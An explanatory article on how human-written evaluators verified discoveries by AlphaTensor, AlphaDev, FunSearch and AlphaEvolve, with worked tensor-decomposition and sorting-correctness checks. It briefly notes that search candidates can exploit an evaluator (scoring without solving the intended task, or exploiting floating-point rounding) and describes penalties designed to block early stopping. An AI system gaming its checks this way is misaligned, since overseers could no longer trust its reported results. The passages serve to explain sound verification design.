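# How automated evaluators certified discoveries by AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

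## How AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for new results

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for new algorithms and mathematical objects. Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, published them between October 2022 and May 2025. AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, and AlphaDev looks for shorter and faster sorting programs. Users can apply FunSearch and AlphaEvolve to many problems for which they can write code that scores a proposed answer. By their developers' account, each system produced results that no person had found before. In each case, human-written code checked whether a result was correct and measured how good it was.

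In AI safety, "scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors could not do themselves and may not be able to judge unaided. The four DeepMind systems are relevant to this problem because people could rely on much of their output without following the search that produced it.

### A shared loop and two kinds of generator

All four systems run the same loop. A *generator* proposes an answer, called the *candidate*. An *evaluator*, code that people wrote before the search began, runs or inspects the candidate and returns a score. Most evaluators include a *correctness check*, a pass-or-fail test that rejects candidates that break the problem's rules. The scores influence what the generator proposes next, and the loop repeats, often many thousands of times.

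The generator in both AlphaTensor and AlphaDev is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves through trial and numerical reward. Both agents descend from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. To reuse it, the researchers turned each search into a single-player game. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, call AlphaTensor's game TensorGame. It starts from a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers that encodes the multiplication of two matrices of a given size. Each move subtracts a simple block from the tensor and adds one multiplication to the algorithm under construction. The player loses one point per move, and reaching a block of zeros in few moves produces an algorithm with few multiplications. For most matrix sizes of interest, the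 player has more than 10<sup>12</sup> possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in chess or Go.

AlphaDev plays AssemblyGame, a game built around a computer processor's low-level instructions (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). Each move appends one instruction to a program, and the reward combines the program's correctness on test inputs with its speed or length. The game is hard to explore because one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program.

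In both games, a neural network takes the current position and returns a probability distribution over possible moves and an estimate of the reward still to come. A tree search uses these to look ahead and choose a move, and finished games become training data for the network. Fawzi and colleagues also trained their network on solved examples, which they made in bulk by adding random simple pieces together to form tensors. This is much easier than splitting a given tensor into a small number of such pieces. The learned guidance greatly reduces the number of candidates a search has to try. Mankowitz and colleagues report that AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs, while a rival method that makes random edits explored as many as 31 trillion.

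FunSearch replaces the game-playing agent with a large language model, a neural network that produces text and code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used Codey, a Google model, without training it further on their problems. FunSearch keeps a database of programs and their scores. To get a new program, it picks two from the database, labels the lower-scoring one "version 0" and the higher-scoring one "version 1", and prompts the model to write version 2. The scores determine which earlier programs go into the prompt but do not change the model. FunSearch discards new programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output, and adds the rest to the database. The database is divided into separate populations, called islands, so that one mediocre idea cannot take over the whole search. Every four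 hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

The model in FunSearch writes programs that generate an answer instead of writing the answer directly. One mathematical object in the paper contains more than 200,000 vectors, but a few lines of code generate it. The user usually also supplies a fixed skeleton, such as a procedure that builds a set one vector at a time, and FunSearch evolves only the function that ranks the vectors.

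Google DeepMind announced FunSearch's successor in the blog post *AlphaEvolve* on 14 May 2025. The accompanying white paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), compares the two systems. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many machines. FunSearch drew millions of samples from a small language model and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, drawn from a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, and performs better with better models. It can also optimize several scores at once and include research papers or expert advice in its prompts.

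In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what they call search mode, where the model writes a program that itself searches for good objects. The program starts from the best object so far and runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model can thus start a search that tries millions of objects and needs little compute.

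### One turn of AlphaEvolve's loop

Before a run, the user supplies an evaluation function and a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts of the program that may change. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the run with a program that trains an image classifier.

The turn begins when the system draws a parent program from its database, along with others that serve as inspiration. In the illustration, the parent has an accuracy of 0.862 and an earlier program 0.796. A component called the prompt sampler combines these programs, their scores and an instruction to improve the parent into a prompt. The language model outputs a diff, a list of passages in the parent and the text to replace them with. Here the diff increases the number of building blocks in the classifier's network from three to six and replaces the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network during training,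 with a related one. The system applies the diff to the parent to produce a child program.

An evaluator then runs the child. It can start with a small trial to weed out faulty programs and run harder tests only if the earlier scores are promising. The system then adds the child and its scores to the database, where the child may become a parent. The database has to preserve variety, so it does not simply rank programs from best to worst. Many of these cycles run in parallel.

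For a mathematical problem the evaluation function can be very short. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The task is to place as many edges as possible on 50 vertices without creating a triangle or a cycle of length four. A minimal evaluator for it, in pseudocode:

```
function evaluate(program):
    edges = run(program, time_limit)
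    if edges is not a set of pairs of distinct vertices from 1 to 50:
        return INVALID
    for each pair of distinct vertices a, b:
        shared = number of vertices with an edge to both a and b
        if a and b have an edge between them and shared >= 1:
            return INVALID        # a triangle
        if shared >= 2:
            return INVALID        # a cycle of length four
    return number of edges        # the score
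```

This version rejects any graph that contains even one triangle. Georgiev and colleagues describe a less strict score, the number of edges minus a penalty for forbidden shapes, which lets a search pass through flawed graphs on the way to a good one. The final graph must still contain no triangles or four-cycles.

### The division of labour between generator and evaluator

The evaluator is far simpler than the generator. The function above examines 1,225 pairs of vertices, and a student could write it in an afternoon. The generator must find a good graph among the 2<sup>1225</sup> possible graphs on 50 labelled vertices, a number with 369 digits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe such problems as "easy to evaluate" though typically "hard to solve". *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which presents a benchmark of such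 problems, calls this difference the "generator-verifier gap". Simple code can still take a lot of computing to run. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend on the order of 100 hours of computing evaluating one candidate.

The score also does not depend on how the generator found the candidate. The function checks a list of edges and returns the same number whether the list came from a lucky guess or a month of search. FunSearch could therefore rely on a language model, even though such models regularly produce plausible falsehoods. A false idea takes some computing time to check and is then discarded.

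The method of generating programs can be replaced while the checks stay the same. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and replaced the evolutionary search with two simpler procedures. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch, then shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran and asks for another batch. With a budget of $20 per problem, the batch procedure matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of the nine problems, and it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

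The generator still matters. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, a newer model than AlphaEvolve had, but their procedures did much worse on one problem, the kissing number in 11 dimensions (how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping). Both reached 438, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. Novikov and colleagues had used the same problem, along with matrix multiplication, to test what evolution contributes, and found that AlphaEvolve did worse without it. The two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest. A good model with a good evaluator is enough for some problems, but others benefit from a more elaborate search.

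People contribute mainly to the evaluator. In the white paper's overview diagram, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". The user's code is therefore the system's only definition of success, and a candidate that satisfies the code without solving the intended problem (an *exploit*) scores as well as one that solves it.

### Validity, quality and novelty

A claim to have discovered something with one of these systems involves three properties. A candidate is *valid* if it meets the definition of a solution, for example if a graph has no triangles or a program sorts correctly. The *quality* of a valid candidate is measured, depending on the problem, by its number of edges or multiplications or by its running time. A result is *novel* if nobody had it before. Evaluators assess validity and quality, and the four systems differ considerably in how they establish validity.

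| System | Published | Generator | What it searches over | Validity check | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | October 2022 | Reinforcement-learning agent | Ways to split a matrix multiplication tensor | The pieces must add up exactly to the tensor | 4×4 matrices in 47 multiplications, in arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaDev | June 2023 | Reinforcement-learning agent | Sequences of processor instructions | The program must give the right output on test inputs | Sorting three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than before |
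| FunSearch | December 2023 | Language model (Codey) | Short Python functions | Code inspects the object that the program produces | A record set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in line |
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Language models (Gemini 2.0) | Whole program files | Differs by problem; the user writes it | 4×4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications |

None of these checks test whether a result is new. The evaluator for the graph problem would give full marks to a graph copied from a textbook, and a language model may well have been trained on that textbook. Romera-Paredes and colleagues answer that a result which beats the best known one on an established open problem cannot simply have been retrieved from the training data. This argument is sound where experts keep a careful record of the best known values, but it covers only improvements. Novikov and colleagues report that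 AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 problems and surpassed it on about 20%. For the 75%, the scores cannot show whether AlphaEvolve rediscovered the construction or recalled it from training data.

Whether a result counts as new also depends on what it is compared with. In a footnote on AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm, the white paper acknowledges that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but excludes them from the comparison because they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

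A result can also be only partly new. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in four-dimensional spaces with finitely many points. Up to trivial changes of variable, they found that its construction matched a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional subspace, although they had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper. The score measured only the size of the sets, not whether they were new.

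## Checking matrix multiplication algorithms by exact algebra

A short program can prove in a fraction of a second that a proposed matrix multiplication algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of matrices of a given size. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both relied on this kind of check.

The ordinary method computes each entry of the product C = AB by multiplying the entries in a row of A by the matching entries in a column of B and adding the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry is c11 = a11b11 + a12b21. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method needs eight in total. For 4×4 matrices it needs 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for the 2×2 case.

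Researchers count multiplications and largely ignore additions because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. A 4,096×4,096 matrix, for example, is also a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2,048×2,048 blocks. Adding two such blocks takes about four million additions, while multiplying them by the ordinary method takes more than eight billion multiplications. Avoiding one of the usual eight block multiplications therefore saves work even if it requires many extra block additions.

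### Strassen's seven products

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write Strassen's scheme as seven products, from which four sums give the entries of C:

```
m1 = a11 (b12 - b22)              c11 = m5 + m4 - m2 + m6
m2 = (a11 + a12) b22              c12 = m2 + m1
m3 = (a21 + a22) b11              c21 = m6 + m3
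m4 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)       c22 = m5 + m7 + m1 - m3
m5 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
m7 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
```

To verify c11, multiply out its four products:

```
 m5 =  a11b11 + a11b22 + a22b11 + a22b22
 m4 =  a12b21 + a12b22 - a22b21 - a22b22
-m2 = -a11b22 - a12b22
 m6 =  a22b21 - a22b11
```

Five of the products, such as a11b22, appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves a11b11 + a12b21, which is the definition of c11.

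The calculation uses no particular values for the entries, so it holds for all values. It also keeps entries of A to the left of entries of B in every product. This matters when the entries are blocks, because the matrix products XY and YX usually differ. Strassen's scheme therefore works on blocks. Two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied by splitting each into four 2×2 blocks, applying the scheme to the blocks, and applying it again to each block product, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

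### From a scheme to a sum of simple tensors

Multiplying out by hand is tedious for larger matrices, but a computer can do the same bookkeeping with a table. The entries of A are numbered a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and so on, and those of B and C likewise. The table, called the matrix multiplication tensor T<sub>n</sub> for n×n matrices, has a 1 at position (i, j, k) if the product a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> belongs in the sum for c<sub>k</sub>, and a 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions and eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the ordinary method. The tensor depends only on the size of the matrices, not on their entries.

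A scheme like Strassen's consists of R products. The r-th product multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of A by a weighted sum of the entries of B, and then enters each output with some further weight. Fawzi and colleagues write the weights as three vectors u<sup>(r)</sup>, v<sup>(r)</sup> and w<sup>(r)</sup>:

m<sub>r</sub> = (u<sub>1</sub><sup>(r)</sup>a<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub><sup>(r)</sup>a<sub>2</sub> + …)(v<sub>1</sub><sup>(r)</sup>b<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub><sup>(r)</sup>b<sub>2</sub> + …)

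c<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub><sup>(1)</sup>m<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub><sup>(R)</sup>m<sub>R</sub>

Substituting the formula for m<sub>r</sub> into the formula for c<sub>k</sub> shows that the scheme counts the product a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> in c<sub>k</sub> exactly Σ<sub>r</sub> u<sub>i</sub><sup>(r)</sup>v<sub>j</sub><sup>(r)</sup>w<sub>k</sub><sup>(r)</sup> times. The scheme is correct if this number equals the entry of T<sub>n</sub> at (i, j, k) for every i, j and k. In compact form:

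T<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>r=1…R</sub> u<sup>(r)</sup> ⊗ v<sup>(r)</sup> ⊗ w<sup>(r)</sup>

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which turns three vectors into a three-dimensional block whose entry at (i, j, k) is u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>w<sub>k</sub>. Such a block is called a rank-one tensor, and the equation decomposes T<sub>n</sub> into R of them. Each term corresponds to one product m<sub>r</sub>, so the algorithm uses R multiplications. Multiplications by the weights aren't counted because the weights are constants, usually small ones such as 1 and −1.

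In Strassen's scheme, for example, a22b22 must not appear in c11, so the tensor has a 0 at that position. m5 contributes +1, m4 contributes −1, and the other five products contribute nothing, so the sum is 0 as required.

The test also never rejects a correct scheme. If the sum is wrong at any position (i, j, k), the scheme returns a wrong value for c<sub>k</sub> when A has a 1 in place i, B has a 1 in place j, and both have zeros elsewhere. So a scheme passes if and only if it is correct for all matrices.

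### TensorGame and the zero tensor

The simple blocks that AlphaTensor subtracts in TensorGame are the rank-one terms of this equation. The state of the game is a tensor S that starts equal to T<sub>n</sub>. On each move, the player chooses three vectors u, v and w with entries from a small fixed set such as {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, the game subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from S, and the player loses one point. The game ends when S contains only zeros or the player reaches a limit on the number of moves.

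If S reaches zero after R moves, the R rank-one tensors the player subtracted add up to T<sub>n</sub>, which is the equation that defines a correct scheme. Reaching zero therefore proves the scheme correct, and the finished algorithm needs no separate test. Every number in the game is an integer, so there is no rounding error. On T<sub>2</sub>, the ordinary method corresponds to a game that removes the eight 1s one at a time and scores −8, while Strassen's scheme corresponds to one that scores −7.

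The agent loses a point per move, so without a further penalty it could gain by stopping early with a partly decomposed tensor. When a game hits the move limit, the agent receives a penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of further terms that the leftover tensor would need. The program calculates this bound by cutting the leftover tensor into matrices and adding up their ranks. The bound corresponds to a real, if inefficient, way of finishing the game, so an unfinished game never scores better than a valid algorithm that continues from the same position.

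AlphaTensor also played the game in about 100,000 randomly generated coordinate systems. Matrix multiplication has a different tensor in each, but the smallest number of terms stays the same, and a solution converts back exactly to the usual coordinates. The agent could therefore reach schemes whose weights, after conversion, lie outside the permitted set. Fawzi and colleagues used only coordinate changes that keep integer weights integer.

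### AlphaTensor's results

Fawzi and colleagues trained a single agent on all matrix sizes up to five, which took about a week. It rediscovered Strassen's scheme with seven multiplications and matched the 23 that Julian Laderman published for 3×3 matrices in 1976. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix, it reduced the best known count from 80 to 76. By combining its schemes, the researchers improved the record for more than 70 sizes up to 12. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, it did not get below 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 different schemes with that many. Before then, the only one known was Strassen's scheme applied twice.

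The best-known result is the 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications, which holds in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In this version of the game, the program reduces every entry modulo 2 after each move, so an entry that comes to 2 counts as 0, although it would be an error in ordinary arithmetic. Reaching zero proves that the scheme works modulo 2 but doesn't show whether it works for ordinary numbers. However, a scheme with integer weights that is correct in ordinary arithmetic is correct in any number system.

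Each proof also covers only one size. Fawzi and colleagues ran AlphaTensor on a related task, multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when rows and columns swap places), and it returned schemes for sizes 3 to 6. The researchers found a pattern in these schemes and extended it to an algorithm for every n. It uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods, but they had to prove the general case themselves.

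### Rounding the output of a numerical search

Each AlphaEvolve candidate is a program that searches for a decomposition numerically instead of assembling a scheme move by move. Google DeepMind supplied a standard starting program. For a chosen number of terms, it fills each term's vectors u, v and w with random numbers, adds up the terms, and measures the distance between the sum and the matrix multiplication tensor. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce this distance, called the loss, and repeats.

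The language models rewrote large parts of this program, in one example through 15 successive changes. They added random noise to the numbers and a penalty that pulls each number towards an integer or half-integer. They also changed the loss to use a slightly noisy copy of the tensor as its target. This did not make the results less reliable, because the loss only guides the search. The evaluator runs the evolved program from several random starting points and scores it by the lowest number of terms it reaches and the share of runs that reach that number.

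A numerical search typically ends with values such as 0.4998 and a sum that matches the tensor almost exactly. An evaluator that accepted a tiny mismatch would certify slightly wrong algorithms, and it could also reward searches that have no exact algorithm to find. For some tensors, a sum with too few terms to match exactly can still come arbitrarily close. The border rank is the smallest number of terms that allows such approximations. Alexandre Sedoglavic and A. V. Smirnov showed in 2021 that 89 terms are enough to approximate the 5×5 tensor arbitrarily closely, while their best exact scheme had 98. A search with 89 terms could therefore keep reducing its error without ever reaching an exact algorithm.

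AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds every entry of u, v and w to the nearest integer or half-integer, then tests whether the sum equals the tensor exactly. The researchers also asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt. Doubling every weight turns halves into whole numbers, and each sum must then come to exactly 8 or 0. A computer can test this without the floating-point rounding error that candidates in other problems have exploited. Rounding the entries can make the evaluator reject a good scheme, such as one that needs weights of 1/3, but it cannot make a wrong scheme pass. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaTensor may also miss efficient algorithms, because its players can use only weights from a fixed set.

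With this method, AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, the number fell from 93 to 90. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications. Its weights are complex numbers, which combine an ordinary number with a multiple of i, the square root of −1. The scheme works for both complex and ordinary matrices, but even for ordinary matrices the intermediate calculations use complex numbers.

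### The work needed to check 48 terms

For 4×4 matrices, A, B and C have 16 entries each, and the tensor has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. Of these, 64 must be 1 and the other 4,032 must be 0. In pseudocode, the whole check is:

```
function verify(u, v, w, R):        # R triples of vectors, 16 numbers each
    for each entry (p,q) of A, entry (s,t) of B and entry (x,y) of C:
        total = sum over r of u[r][p,q] * v[r][s,t] * w[r][x,y]
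        target = 1 if p == x and q == s and t == y, else 0
        if total != target:
            return INVALID
    return R                        # the number of multiplications
```

With 48 terms, each of the 4,096 entries is a sum of 48 products of three numbers. Computing all 196,608 products and adding them up takes roughly 590,000 multiplications and additions when the weights are ordinary numbers, and about five times as many when they are complex. Finding a decomposition with few terms is far harder. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

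The check is equivalent to running the scheme on 256 pairs of matrices, one for each way of placing a single 1 in A and a single 1 in B. Correct answers on all 256 prove that the scheme works for every A and B, whereas for most programs they would only be good evidence. This is because any A and B are weighted sums of these simple matrices, and the scheme's output is the corresponding weighted sum of its outputs on the 256 pairs.

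A sceptic can check the result with only a program like the one above and the 48 triples of vectors, which Google DeepMind published online. The sceptic needs to read closely only the line that defines the target, because a mistake there would make the program verify a different operation.

### Why some schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications do not count

The older 4×4 schemes that the AlphaEvolve white paper leaves out of its comparison rely on a property that blocks don't have. The computer scientist Shmuel Winograd published the basic trick in 1968. For ordinary numbers,

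x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> = (x<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub>)(x<sub>2</sub> + y<sub>1</sub>) − x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>y<sub>2</sub>

Here x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> come from a row of A, and y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> from a column of B. The identity replaces two multiplications with three, but x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> depends only on the row and y<sub>1</sub>y<sub>2</sub> only on the column, so both products can be reused across several entries of C. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two mixed products, which makes 32. The four rows together need another eight products, and so do the four columns, for a total of 48.

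Multiplying out the right-hand side gives y<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> where the left-hand side has x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub>. These products are equal for numbers but usually not for blocks, so the trick fails when the entries are matrices. A tensor decomposition cannot express the trick, because every term multiplies a sum of A entries by a sum of B entries, and a factor such as x<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> mixes the two. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve express their candidates as tensor decompositions, which excludes such schemes.

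Researchers count multiplications mainly because a scheme can be applied repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices. If a scheme for 4×4 matrices uses R multiplications, applying it in k rounds handles N×N matrices with N = 4<sup>k</sup>. This takes R<sup>k</sup> multiplications, which equals N<sup>log<sub>4</sub> R</sup>. The exponent is about 2.807 for R = 49 and 2.792 for R = 48.

| 4×4 scheme | Multiplications | Exponent | Multiplications for 4,096×4,096 matrices |
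|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 64 | 3 | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen's scheme, applied twice | 49 | 2.807 | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | 2.792 | 12.2 billion |
| AlphaTensor (modulo 2 only) | 47 | 2.777 | 10.8 billion |

Theoretical algorithms reach much lower exponents, around 2.37, but they only pay off for matrices of astronomical size.

### Later schemes from other methods

AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 was 96 multiplications, and it lasted only days. In the same month the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, of the University of Linz, announced a scheme with 95. They went on to develop a method called flip-graph search. It starts from any correct scheme, such as the ordinary method, and looks for two terms that share a factor. It then rewrites them with the identity

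a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c)

This "flip" changes the terms but not their sum. After many random flips, two terms may share two factors, and the search can then merge them, since a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ b ⊗ (c + c′). Each merge removes one multiplication. Every scheme along the way is correct by construction, so the search does not need to test for correctness. Moosbauer and Michael Poole used a version of the method in 2025 to multiply 5×5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with 93 multiplications. AlphaEvolve matched this figure.

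Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a 48-term scheme for complex 4×4 matrices. However, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) points out that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's. He used nonlinear least squares, a classical numerical technique. The paper adds that Kaporin's scheme requires complex numbers, and credits the proof to *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026).

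AlphaEvolve's scheme can do without them, as Dumas and colleagues showed in June 2025. They used a symmetry of matrix multiplication. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U · (U<sup>−1</sup>AV)(V<sup>−1</sup>BW) · W<sup>−1</sup>

One can therefore apply a known scheme to U<sup>−1</sup>AV and V<sup>−1</sup>BW and convert the result back. Since U, V and W are constants, this changes the weights but not the number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues looked for matrices that would remove every i from the weights. The scheme's 48 terms fall into families of 16 and 32, and four symmetries generate each family from a single term. The researchers therefore only needed matrices that made those two terms and the four symmetries rational (made of fractions). The resulting scheme works in any number system that allows division by two. Arithmetic modulo 2 does not allow it, but AlphaTensor's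 47-term scheme works there.

Their paper prints all 48 rational terms, so anyone can run the 4,096-entry check on them. It also converts AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix with 63 multiplications. The July 2026 revision of the paper still lists 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, and 47 modulo 2. Their 2026 paper addresses numerical accuracy and keeps the same number of multiplications.

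### What a passing check leaves open

A decomposition with 48 terms proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but a scheme with 47 for ordinary numbers may exist. Nobody knows the minimum even for 3×3 matrices. The best 3×3 schemes that AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found use 23 multiplications, which may be the minimum, or both searches may have missed something better.

The check ignores additions, which can outweigh the saving in multiplications. Strassen's scheme uses 18 additions and subtractions. If the recursion runs all the way down to single numbers, multiplying N×N matrices with it takes about 7N<sup>2.807</sup> total operations. Dumas and colleagues give about 8.19N<sup>2.792</sup> for the rational 48-term scheme and about 9.88N<sup>2.792</sup> for the more accurate variant they published in 2026. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, Strassen's scheme needs about 97 billion operations and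 the 48-term scheme with the lower count needs about 100 billion, despite using 1.6 billion fewer multiplications. That version overtakes Strassen's scheme at roughly 38,000 rows, and the more accurate variant does so at about 11 billion rows, far beyond any matrix that a computer could store. Practical software stops the recursion early, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that saving one multiplication in 49 does little to determine which scheme needs fewer operations overall.

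Soon after the announcement, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications might amount to anywhere from 50 to 144 for matrices of real numbers. The rational scheme, published later the same month, removed this objection. The operation counts above still support his wider doubt that the improvement has much practical value.

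The check also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers usually store rounded numbers. A scheme that adds and subtracts many entries before it multiplies can magnify the rounding errors. Dumas and colleagues bound the largest error in the result by a factor that grows with N, multiplied by the size of the input matrices. The growth depends on whether "size" means the largest entry or the root of the sum of squares of all entries:

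| Scheme | Error growth, inputs measured by largest entry | Error growth, inputs measured by root of sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen | N<sup>3.585</sup> | N<sup>2.772</sup> |
| Rational 48-term scheme (2025) | N<sup>4.085</sup> | N<sup>2.628</sup> |
| More accurate 48-term variant (2026) | N<sup>3.605</sup> | N<sup>2.335</sup> |

All three schemes pass the exact check. Strassen's has the best accuracy guarantee when inputs are measured by their largest entry, and the 2026 variant has the best under the other measure. In experiments on random matrices with normally distributed entries, the 2026 variant was almost always the most accurate. Dumas and colleagues found it among the symmetric versions of the 48-term scheme, all of which are correct, so they could search for accuracy without risking correctness.

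Speed on a real machine also depends partly on how the hardware moves data and which operations it can combine. Fawzi and colleagues therefore added running time to AlphaTensor's reward. When a game ended in a correct algorithm, the program compiled it, timed it on the target chip, and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the score. They tested this by multiplying 8,192×8,192 matrices, split into 4×4 arrangements of blocks, on an Nvidia graphics processor and one of Google's own AI chips. AlphaTensor found algorithms that ran faster on these chips than Strassen's scheme applied twice. They used the same number of multiplications and more additions, but the compiler could merge their operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. Reaching the zero tensor proves that these algorithms are correct on any hardware, but the speed measurements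 apply only to the chip and software tested.

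## Checking sorting programs by running every possible order

A finite set of tests can prove that one of AlphaDev's small sorting programs is correct, as with matrix multiplication schemes. Three 32-bit numbers have about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible combinations of values, but 13 test inputs are enough to prove that a program sorts all of them, as long as it uses only a few kinds of instruction.

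### The rules of AssemblyGame

Sorting software usually splits a long list into shorter pieces and passes the smallest ones to a routine that sorts a few numbers. One long sort calls these routines many times, so small improvements add up. Mankowitz and colleagues had AlphaDev build such routines from a small subset of the instructions for x86 processors, which are common in desktop computers and servers.

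The routines that sort a fixed number of values use three kinds of instruction. A *move* copies a value between memory and a register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots), or between two registers. A *comparison* sets a flag that records whether one value is less than, equal to or greater than another. A *conditional move* copies a value only if the flag has a particular setting, such as "less". These programs are branchless, meaning they contain no jumps, so the processor executes the same instructions in the same order whatever the input.

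A position in the game consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after it has run on every test input. A game lasts a limited number of turns, and some instructions are illegal, such as reading a register that does not yet hold a value.

After each turn, the evaluator runs the program on all the test inputs and compares each output with the correctly sorted sequence. Daniel Mankowitz told The Next Web (2023) that the team penalised AlphaDev for mistakes and rewarded it for sorting more and more of the sequences correctly. An unfinished program can therefore earn partial credit, but it wins only if every output is right. The speed part of the reward is either a penalty for program length or the measured running time (*latency*). For AlphaDev-S, the rival version that makes random edits to a program, the paper gives the trade-off as a formula:

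cost = correctness + α × performance

Here "correctness" is the number of elements the program leaves out of place, "performance" is the program's length, and α is a weight. AlphaDev-S uses the same testing code as AlphaDev.

Timing a program takes much longer than counting its instructions. AlphaDev's benchmarking service took 1,000 measurements of a program across several machines, running it on 10,000 random inputs for each one. It kept the fifth percentile, assuming that most disturbances only make a program slower. AlphaDev avoided most of this work by training its network to predict latency, so the service timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs the search generated.

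### Why 13 inputs are enough for three numbers

A program made only of moves, comparisons and conditional moves copies its inputs without calculating new values from them, and the results of the comparisons alone determine which copies it makes.

In the inputs (5, 9, 5) and (−2, 40, −2), the first and third numbers are equal and the second is larger. When a program runs on each input, every memory cell starts with the corresponding number in both runs. A move keeps the cells matched. A comparison gives the same result in both runs, so the next conditional move copies in both or in neither. The cells therefore still match after every instruction, so if the program sorts one input, it sorts the other.

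One test per pattern of order is therefore enough. Three numbers have 13 patterns: six with all numbers different, six with exactly two equal, and one with all three equal. In general, the number of patterns for N numbers is

Σ<sub>k=1…N</sub> S(N, k) · k!

where S(N, k) is the number of ways to divide N items into k groups. The items in a group are equal, and k! counts the possible orders of the groups. For four numbers this gives 1 + 14 + 36 + 24 = 75.

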